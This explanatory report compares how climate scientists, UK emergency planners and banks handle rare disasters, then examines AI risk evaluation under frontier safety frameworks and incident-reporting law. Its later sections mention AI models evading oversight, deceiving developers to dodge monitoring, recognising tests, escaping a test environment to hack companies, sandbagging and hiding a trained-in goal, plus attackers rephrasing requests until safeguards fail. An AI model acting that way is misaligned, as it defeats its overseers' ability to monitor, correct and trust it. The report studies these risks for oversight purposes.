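In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres between the end of the 20th century and the 2090s. Ice sheets can raise the sea by melting at the surface or by sliding into the water faster. Scientists could model the melting but could not yet model the faster sliding properly. The IPCC stated in the heading of its table that the range excluded "future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow".

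The reason given below the table was that "a basis in published literature is lacking". As a rough illustration, the IPCC (2007) calculated that if ice flow sped up in step with global temperature, it would add 10 to 20 centimetres to the top of the range. The IPCC could not rule out a larger rise and did not know enough to give an upper bound.

Many readers looked only at the table. The previous report, in 2001, had given a range of 9 to 88 centimetres, so journalists wrote that the IPCC had lowered its worst case from 88 centimetres to 59. Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer, explained the mistake in RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists. The figure of 88 had included 18 centimetres for uncertainty about land ice. By 2007 scientists were less sure how the ice would behave, so they moved most of this uncertainty out of the range and into the text, which made the published range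 look more reassuring.

Even the IPCC's own volume on the impacts of climate change described the new projections as smaller than those of 2001, although it went on to mention ice flow. Other publications kept the warning. *Future Sea Level Changes*, an American government web page, stated that nobody could yet give an upper limit for sea-level rise this century. *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century*, a chart from the Norwegian environmental centre GRID-Arendal, extended the IPCC's bar in a lighter colour to allow for the "poorly quantified" ice.

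Rahmstorf also objected that the table still included some ice flow. The IPCC had assumed that the extra flow observed between 1993 and 2003 would continue at the same rate, which added about 3 centimetres in the warmest scenario. He thought this assumption had no scientific basis. In Yankelovich's terms, the 3 centimetres was an arbitrary number, and readers could not separate it from the better estimates in the same range. The German delegation, to which Rahmstorf belonged, proposed removing it and discussing ice flow only in the text, but found no support. Removing it would have been more honest, but it would also have lowered the figures slightly and might have encouraged the same headlines.

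*The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) uses interviews and IPCC documents to investigate why the IPCC stopped making a prediction for the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. In 2001 the IPCC had considered the ice sheet's collapse this century very unlikely. The paper attributes the missing prediction partly to new observations that undermined this view, and partly to how the IPCC selected its authors and how they worked together in their writing groups. So IPCC authors organised differently might have produced at least a rough range.

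### The dashed line in the 2021 report

*Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Scientists can express the first with a single probability distribution. The second, which the paper calls ambiguity, arises when reasonable analysts produce different distributions and cannot agree on how much to trust each one.

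For its 2021 report, the IPCC compared four sets of projections of sea-level rise. Two used established groups of ice-sheet models. A third assumed that tall ice cliffs on the Antarctic coast could collapse under their own weight, and the fourth used expert judgement. The IPCC took the range between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of each set, which covers the middle two-thirds of its outcomes. It then combined these ranges by taking the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit. If one method gives 0.6 to 0.9 metres and another gives 0.7 to 1.6, the combined range is 0.6 to 1.6. Its width reflects how much the methods' results differ.

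This was done first for the methods rated medium confidence, and then for all four. The table shows the projected rise by 2100, compared with the average for 1995 to 2014.

| Emissions | Medium-confidence range | Low-confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.32–0.62 m | 0.32–0.79 m |
| Very high | 0.63–1.01 m | 0.63–1.60 m |

Including the less trusted methods adds 17 centimetres to the top of the range if emissions are low and 59 centimetres if they are very high. Readers can therefore see how much the scientists' ignorance affects the range, and that the effect is largest in a much hotter world.

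Neither range covers the most extreme outcomes. As RealClimate (2021) reported, the IPCC warned separately that with very high emissions, sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 "cannot be ruled out". The main sea-level chart in its summary for policymakers includes a dashed line above the shaded ranges for a low-likelihood, high-impact case. In 2007 the equivalent warning appeared only in the text. Kopp and colleagues point out that figures and tables get more attention than text, so officials are more likely to keep a warning that appears in the chart when they simplify the projections for local planners.

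The scenario shown by the dashed line may still be wrong. SciTechDaily's *Rethinking the “Doomsday Glacier”* (2024) describes a Dartmouth study that found a rapid collapse of Antarctica's Thwaites Glacier this century highly unlikely. If later work confirms this, the IPCC can lower the dashed line without changing the medium-confidence range. If it had merged the two into one range, readers would not know which part of the projection the new evidence affected.

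### Britain's reasonable worst case

The British government publishes a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious emergencies the country could face. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and covers 95 risks and linked scenarios, from terrorist attacks to heatwaves. The government assesses slower, "chronic" problems such as climate change separately.

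For each risk, officials write a reasonable worst-case scenario. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, they imagine a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and other services for several weeks. Officials use the scenario to plan, not to predict.

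Officials then give each scenario separate scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. The likelihood score is based on the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years, or in the next two for deliberate attacks. The impact score combines seven kinds of harm, including damage to the economy, essential services and the environment. The table gives the likelihood bands from the 2026 edition and the bands for deaths and economic cost from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025).

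| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

A national power cut can therefore appear on the same chart as a common kind of cyberattack, even if it has never happened. The 2025 edition also draws lines around each risk's position to show how uncertain its scores are. But the scale can't distinguish between the very worst events. An accident that killed 1,100 people would get the same score for deaths as the edition's pandemic scenario, in which 840,000 people die.

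### One influenza pandemic

Before 2020, the UK government's two main scenarios for infectious disease were an influenza pandemic and an outbreak of a new disease, which officials assumed would be far smaller. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* compares the assumptions behind the two scenarios.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from a new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
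| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Covid-19, a new disease that wasn't influenza, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. That is about a thousand times the deaths in the 2019 scenario for a new disease, but well below those in the influenza scenario. The government had imagined a catastrophe of this size, but only from influenza.

The figure of 200 came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by another coronavirus. In 2013, an expert committee had called a similar outbreak probable, but cautioned that it could not estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. The health department nevertheless based its scenario only on SARS. Official methods may have encouraged this reliance on the past. Internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) called for scenarios based on suitable background information, such as accurate datasets and historical precedent.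 The department showed the streetlight effect by planning for a repeat of SARS, on which it had good data, rather than for a worse coronavirus, on which it had none.

The government had a reasonable defence. It expected a plan for influenza to work for other diseases that spread through the air, and many of the same measures would help against them. Experts across the Western world had also advised that influenza was the greatest threat, and the Inquiry agrees that it still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning unit from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that her staff lacked the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios.

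The influenza scenario assumed that nobody would stop the disease from spreading, so planners concentrated on treating the sick and managing the dead. The scenario for a new disease assumed that officials would trace infected people's contacts, but it covered only a small outbreak. Because no scenario combined a pandemic with an attempt to contain it, planners gave too little thought to the tests, contact tracers and isolation measures that containment would require.

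The Inquiry recommends that the government plan for a wider range of scenarios and give less weight to likelihood, since the likelihood of many emergencies can't be estimated with confidence. But if planners ignored likelihood, they would have no reason to prepare for a pandemic before an asteroid strike. A sensible compromise is to look for capabilities that would help in many scenarios, including ones that planners haven't thought of. In an update on its response, the UK government (2025) described a pilot that would assess its capabilities against a broader range of scenarios.

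The 2026 register prioritises planning for "disease X", an unknown pathogen that could cause a pandemic. Officials put the chance of such a pandemic within five years at 5 to 25 per cent and give it the highest impact score. They assume that up to half the population will fall ill, as in the 2014 influenza scenario, but say the true share could be higher or lower. The category is now broad enough to include another Covid. This breadth will improve preparations only if planners also consider diseases that spread differently from influenza or have very different effects.

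### Value at risk

Banks had a different problem before the financial crisis of 2007–09, because they had plenty of data. Each bank calculated its value at risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day. A bank with a one-day value at risk of $10 million at the 99 per cent level expects to lose less than $10 million on 99 days out of 100. One common method is to work out what the bank's current investments would have gained or lost on each of the last 500 trading days. The fifth-worst result is roughly the value at risk, because only 1 per cent of the results are at least that bad.

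Value at risk does not measure how bad the hundredth day could be. Two banks may both have a value at risk of $10 million, even though one would lose $12 million on its worst day and the other would lose $1 billion and fail.

The estimate also depends on the days that the bank includes. Suppose that daily gains and losses follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation, a measure of their typical size, of $4 million. The value at risk is then:

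2.33 × $4 million ≈ $9.3 million

If markets become three times as volatile, the standard deviation rises to $12 million. The bank will then lose more than $9.3 million on about 22 days out of 100 instead of 1. The bank used a correct formula, but it relied on data from a calm period to predict losses in a turbulent one.

UBS, a Swiss bank, lost $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007. It told its shareholders that its risk models had relied on five years of data from a period of relatively good growth. A bank's 99 per cent value at risk is a daily loss that it should expect to exceed on only two or three days a year. UBS exceeded it on 29 days in 2007.

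Data from calm markets can also make a crisis more likely. When a bank's value at risk falls, regulators require it to hold less capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses), so it can make larger bets just before conditions change. After the 2008 crisis, regulators told banks to calculate a second value at risk using data from a period of severe losses, such as that year, and to hold capital against both figures.

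### The American stress test of 2009

A stress test starts with a severe scenario instead of a probability. Supervisors describe a recession and estimate what it would do to each bank:

capital left = capital today + earnings in the scenario − losses in the scenario

If the capital left is below a set minimum, the bank has to raise the difference. For example, a bank with $10 billion of capital that would earn $4 billion and lose $9 billion would have $5 billion left. If the minimum is $6 billion, it has to raise another $1 billion.

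In early 2009 investors did not know which American banks were close to failure. Supervisors tested the 19 largest, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets, against two scenarios. The first followed private economists' forecasts, and the second assumed a worse economy.

| | Forecast, 2009 | Forecast, 2010 | Worse case, 2009 | Worse case, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | 2.1% | −3.3% | 0.5% |
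| Unemployment | 8.4% | 8.8% | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Change in house prices | −14% | −4% | −22% | −7% |

On 7 May 2009 the supervisors published results for each bank. They estimated that the 19 banks would lose about $600 billion over two years in the worse case, and that ten of them needed a combined $75 billion in additional capital, including $34 billion for Bank of America.

The supervisors cited forecasters who gave about a 15 per cent chance of growth and unemployment as bad as in the worse case. But they did not use these odds in the calculation, so an executive who thought the true figure was 5 per cent still had to raise the money.

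Unemployment averaged 9.3 per cent in 2009, higher than in the severe scenario, although house prices fell much less than supervisors had assumed. The exercise still helped to restore confidence in the banks, and most of those that needed capital raised it within months. This was partly because the government had promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it from investors. Without that promise, publishing a list of weak banks could have started a panic.

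### The scenario that the Federal Reserve did not choose

Stress tests became regular, but supervisors mostly kept testing for a deep recession in which interest rates fell or stayed low. During 2022 the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 4 per cent to fight inflation. Bonds that pay a low fixed rate lose value when rates rise, and Silicon Valley Bank held many of them. By the end of the year it had unrecognised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to keep until they matured, nearly as much as all its capital. On 9 March 2023, its customers withdrew $42 billion. The bank failed the next day, and two other large American banks failed within two months.

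Critics faulted the Federal Reserve for not testing banks against rising interest rates even while it was raising them. The criticism is fair, but a better scenario might not have saved Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had grown so quickly that it would not have faced the supervisors' stress test until 2024, and the test measured capital losses rather than sudden withdrawals by customers. The bank's own models had also shown trouble. According to the Federal Reserve's review of the failure, managers responded in 2022 by changing the assumptions about how long customers would keep their money in the bank, which made the risk look smaller.

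Stress tests remove the need to estimate a probability, but someone still has to choose the scenario. If supervisors test for the same kind of crisis every year, banks will learn to survive that crisis and may take more of the risks the test leaves out. In 2024 the Federal Reserve tested several extra scenarios, including one that combined rising rates with a shortage of funding, and published the aggregate results alongside those of the main test. The extra scenarios did not require banks to raise capital, so they informed supervisors but put less pressure on bank managers than the main test did.

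### Decisions without a probability

Planners who list an unquantified risk beside the others still have to decide how much to spend on it. Cost-benefit analysis normally multiplies each outcome by its probability, which planners can't do when experts disagree about the probabilities. Kopp and colleagues suggest that planners start with measures they are unlikely to regret and agree in advance on what to do if conditions reach certain thresholds.

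Suppose a town can build a low sea wall for £100 million or a high one for £180 million. For £102 million, it can build a low wall on foundations strong enough to raise it later, which would cost another £80 million. If it builds the ordinary low wall and the sea rises too far, it will have to replace it with the high one. Let p be the chance that the town eventually needs the high wall. Ignoring inflation and interest, the average costs in millions of pounds are:

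| Choice | Average cost | If p is 1% | If p is 20% | If p is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 100 + 180p | 101.8 | 136 | 278.2 |
| Low wall on strong foundations | 102 + 80p | 102.8 | 118 | 181.2 |
| High wall | 180 | 180 | 180 | 180 |

The strong foundations are the cheapest choice for any chance between 2 and 97.5 per cent. An engineer who puts the chance at 5 per cent and one who puts it at 60 per cent can therefore agree on what to build, though both need to accept that it is above 2 per cent.

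A coastal town can wait to raise its sea wall because the sea rises slowly enough for engineers to measure it and finish the work in time. A new virus can spread around the world within weeks, and customers can empty a bank in two days. For those risks, planners can't safely put off expensive preparations until a measurement reaches a threshold. Laboratories must be able to expand testing, and banks must have enough capital, before anyone knows whether the extra capacity or capital will be needed.

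## Which of these practices has AI evaluation adopted?

AI developers and governments have adopted, in some form, most of the practices that refineries, nuclear regulators, banks and emergency planners use for rare disasters. They have made the most progress with leading indicators, since several developers now add safeguards based on what a model can do, before anyone has misused it. Near-miss reporting has barely begun, and step-by-step estimates of the risk of an AI-enabled attack still depend heavily on experts' guesses.

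### Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, added Tracked Capability Levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. The company wanted to "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner", according to an update to Flynn, King and Dragan's post *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

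There are two tracked levels. A model reaches the first if it helps people with modest resources enough to create a material risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack causing significant harm. It reaches the second, for stealth and situational awareness, if it can learn enough about its surroundings, and evade basic oversight well enough, that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Cyberattacks and manipulation have critical levels but no tracked ones.

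When a model reaches a tracked level, staff must develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk. An internal body must find that risk acceptable before the company releases the model. A critical level also requires a safety case, a documented argument that the risk is acceptable. For the stealth level, staff must repeat the assessment periodically and include high-risk uses inside the company. If those uses are too risky, the company must add safeguards, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

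Results from August 2026 suggest that the tracked level for weapons does not always give the earlier warning. In *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind ruled out the tracked level "with reasonable confidence" because the model lacked the depth to complete the attack scenarios the company considered most important. But in tests for the critical level, some experts obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios. The model therefore reached the alert threshold, an early-warning line for the critical level, without reaching the tracked level that is supposed to come first. The warning came from a threshold that earlier versions of the framework already had. The tests may have used different scenarios or required different amounts of expert steering, but the published table doesn't explain why the results differ.

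A reviewer at GovAI, a research organisation, had anticipated part of this problem in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer praises the tracked levels as good practice but notes that the framework never explains how significant harm differs from severe harm. The reviewer also calls the stealth level vague, because outsiders cannot tell which tests would decide whether a model has reached it.

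The stealth level became relevant in October, when the company released a more capable model, Gemini 4 Argon. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes the safety report, in which the company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the stealth level and the critical levels for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The company added safeguards, including a system for monitoring agents. Mowshowitz welcomed the 217-page report but often couldn't tell what its scores meant. He also noted that Argon recognised that it was being tested much more often than earlier models had, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

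Google DeepMind can also observe its own researchers to assess whether AI is speeding up AI research, which gives more direct evidence than a quiz score would. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant acceleration of the whole research process, although AI is automating some parts of it.

The framework still gives counts of past harm a role. When staff decide whether safeguards are strong enough, they may consider how often people have attempted that kind of misuse, and weaker safeguards may be enough if attempts seem unlikely. This is reasonable for common misuse, but for biological attacks, a lack of recorded attempts is only weak evidence that the risk is low. Records of attempts are still more informative than records of successful attacks alone.

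### Incident reports and near misses

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Under the EU Code of Practice, the time allowed for a first report depends on the harm and runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The table compares the two. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

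| Event | California's SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies because a developer loses control of a model | 15 days | 10 days |
| An AI-enabled attack seriously and irreversibly disrupts a power grid | 15 days, if the harm is catastrophic | 2 days |
| Thieves copy a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No duty | 5 days |
| A model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days | No specific duty |
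| A safeguard stops an attack before it does any harm | No duty | No separate duty |

Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires developers to report near misses in general. SB 53 comes closest with its rule on deception, which applies even if nobody is hurt, but not to tests designed to provoke the deception. The EU Code says developers should use information about near misses when identifying risks, and include it as background when reporting a related serious incident. An agent that got through three of four barriers before someone stopped it might therefore never appear in a regulator's records.

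SB 53's reporting duty may not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, the clearest public example so far of a precursor to a larger attack by AI agents. Nobody was hurt, so the attack would probably have to qualify under the rule on deception. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* mentions a Wall Street Journal report of a similar case, in which Gemini models escaped their testing environment and hacked three companies. A refinery would record a comparable failure of its safety systems even if it caused no injuries.

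A reporting duty also depends on the developer noticing the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring will have few incidents to report. OpenAI, for example, failed to notice the Hugging Face attack.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries could warn officials before an incident. The state's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027, so as of late 2026 outsiders had little basis for judging how well the reporting system worked.

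Aviation gets many of its near-miss reports by promising pilots confidentiality and, in most cases, no penalty for honest mistakes. SB 53 usefully protects employees who warn of catastrophic dangers, but it doesn't offer a comparable way for an engineer to report her own mistake, such as accidentally giving an agent internet access for an hour, even though others could learn from it.

### Step-by-step models of an attack

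*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, does for nine kinds of cyberattack roughly what fault trees and event trees do for meltdowns. Its models combine four factors:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance that an attack succeeds × harm per success

The researchers break each attack into steps using a public catalogue of hackers' methods. They then estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on two hacking benchmarks. Some estimates come from human experts in a Delphi study and others from language models that stand in for experts. To produce a range of possible harm instead of a single figure, the researchers run a simulation that repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its estimated range and combines the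 values. They found that AI helped attackers in all the attack models, but in different ways.

The uncertainty grows quickly, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 groups each attack 15 times a year with AI's help, 3 per cent of attacks succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is 100 × 15 × 0.03 × $1 million, or $45 million a year. Suppose also that experts are 90 per cent sure that each of these four estimates is within a multiple of three of the true value, in either direction. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90 per cent range for the result extends by a multiple of 3^√4, or nine, in either direction, from $5 million to $405 million. If the experts err in the same direction on every estimate, perhaps because they all overrate AI, the result could be wrong by a multiple of 81.

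Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a cyber risk model in which experts estimate what each step of an attack costs and how far AI could reduce that cost. Evaluators can use such estimates to decide what to test first. If AI halves the cost of a $60,000 step, the attacker saves $30,000, while halving the cost of a $4,000 step saves $2,000. An evaluator should therefore test the more expensive step first, even if the cheaper one is easier to turn into a benchmark.

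The weakest part of these models is the link between a test score and a real attack. Cyberattacks are common enough that researchers can check some of their estimates against records, but they would have far less data for checking a model of a biological attack. Song and colleagues call quantitative risk assessment for AI an important open research area and point out that better measurements would reduce the need for large safety margins.

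### Rehearsing a severe scenario

AI has nothing as demanding as bank stress tests, but governments and developers have adopted exercises based on assumed emergencies. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency brought together more than 50 specialists from government and industry for a four-hour rehearsal of a security incident involving an AI system. It ran a second exercise that September, and in January 2025 it published a playbook on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents.

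OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, recommended safety drills at least once a year. According to the text reproduced by AGORA, the drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies and to test how staff would respond under business and cultural pressure. The second aim is a good one because a company may know how to shut a model down and still hesitate to do it before a product launch. No results from these drills appear to be public.

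Exercises like these can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but they lack the pass mark that made the American bank tests effective. An equivalent test for AI might simulate agents escaping on a Friday night and measure how long staff take to notice and stop them. A developer that exceeded a fixed time limit would have to improve its monitoring before running its most capable agents again.

### The search for dangers nobody has listed

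All these methods require someone to describe a danger first. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 framework that its list of risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a workstream to look for "unknown unknowns". The Preparedness team was to watch for signs of new dangers in research and in observed misuse, and to include its findings in a report to OpenAI's leaders and board, normally every month. Any team could propose a change to the framework by submitting a case with the evidence for and against it.

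The 2025 version no longer includes the workstream as a separate part and relies on its criteria and Research Categories. OpenAI's list did grow in some ways. Sandbagging, for example, was not a separate category in 2023 but became a Research Category in 2025. It isn't clear whether the workstream contributed to this, so its effectiveness is hard to judge.

The EU Code now requires a similar search. Besides assessing the four named risks, signatories must list other possible risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, and decide which are serious enough to assess. They must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. Google DeepMind says it, too, keeps looking for new risk domains, though the four in its framework largely match the Code's.

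Researchers can estimate how much an unsuccessful search should reassure them by planting a known problem and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Only the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal. Four teams and one planted problem are too few to give a reliable success rate, and a real danger may be harder to find than a planted one. But the result suggests that outside investigators need more access than an ordinary customer has.

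### What does not transfer well

AI models often gain new abilities between tests, unlike a refinery's pipes, which corrode but gain none between inspections. In 2023 OpenAI planned to retest whenever a model's effective computing power, a measure that also counts better algorithms, more than doubled. Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of further training, with a safety buffer to cover the gap between tests.

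Google DeepMind's current framework relies more on judgement. Staff fully assess a new model before its first public release, and fully assess a later version only if it has gained abilities that could undermine the earlier conclusion. *Gemini 3.8 Flash*, for example, relies on the results for version 3.7 because the company found no material improvement in the relevant areas. Staff compare each new version with the last one they fully assessed, so small gains shouldn't accumulate unnoticed over several releases, provided the lighter checks on later versions are sensitive enough to detect them.

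Attackers cause a different problem because they can keep rewording a request until a safeguard fails, whereas a reactor pump with a 1 in 100 chance of failing doesn't become more likely to fail because someone wants it to. If a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). The developer may ban them first, but they can open another account or use another company's model. Google DeepMind says its tests must be conservative because outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities than its own evaluators do.

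AI evaluators also have no failure data for safeguards like the data on pumps and valves, and figures from one model may not apply to the next. Song and colleagues note that simple design details can greatly change the results of tests of a model's values. Combining safeguards is difficult too, because a single trick might defeat two filters at once, just as the loss of a shared power supply stops two pumps.

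### Dividing a testing budget

Evaluators have to divide their money among risks despite these gaps. Suppose an institute has $20 million a year to spend on testing for fraud, cyberattacks and biological attacks. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

The first table shows two sets of assumptions. In both, a biological catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. AI adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of such a catastrophe in set A, and 1 in 500 in set B. The last row assumes that each doubling of a domain's testing budget prevents the same further share of that domain's harm.

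| | Fraud | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly harm added by AI, set A | $10 billion | $4.5 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Average yearly harm added by AI, set B | $2 billion | $4.5 billion | $4 billion |
| Harm prevented by each doubling of the testing budget | 1% | 2% | 5% |

Multiplying the harm by the percentage gives each domain a weight. In set A the weights are $100 million for fraud, $90 million for cyberattacks and $10 million for biological attacks. Under the doubling assumption, the benefit of an extra dollar is proportional to a domain's weight divided by what the institute already spends there. The best split makes that benefit equal everywhere, so each domain's share of the budget matches its share of the total weight:

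spending on a domain = $20 million × domain's weight / total weight

| Assumptions | Fraud | Cyberattacks | Biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | $10.0m | $9.0m | $1.0m |
| Set A, with set B's figure for fraud | $3.3m | $15.0m | $1.7m |
| Set A, with set B's chance of a biological catastrophe | $5.1m | $4.6m | $10.3m |
| Set B | $1.3m | $5.8m | $12.9m |

Cutting the fraud figure to a fifth mostly moves money from fraud to cyberattacks. Raising the assumed chance of a biological catastrophe increases spending on that domain tenfold, partly because the chance differs twentyfold between the two sets, while the fraud figure differs only fivefold. But four years without a catastrophe would be about 99.96 per cent likely in set A and 99.2 per cent likely in set B, so the record provides almost no evidence for choosing between them.

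The institute can make some decisions without an exact figure. With these numbers, biological attacks deserve more money than cyberattacks if AI adds more than about a 1 in 1,100 chance of catastrophe per year. Two experts who estimate that chance at 1 in 500 and 1 in 50 can agree on that ranking, though not on the full budget.

The quality of the tests also matters. If each doubling of spending on biological tests prevented only 0.5 per cent of the harm instead of 5 per cent, the biological share in set B would fall from $12.9 million to $3.1 million. An institute in that position should look for a more informative test before buying more of the ones it has.
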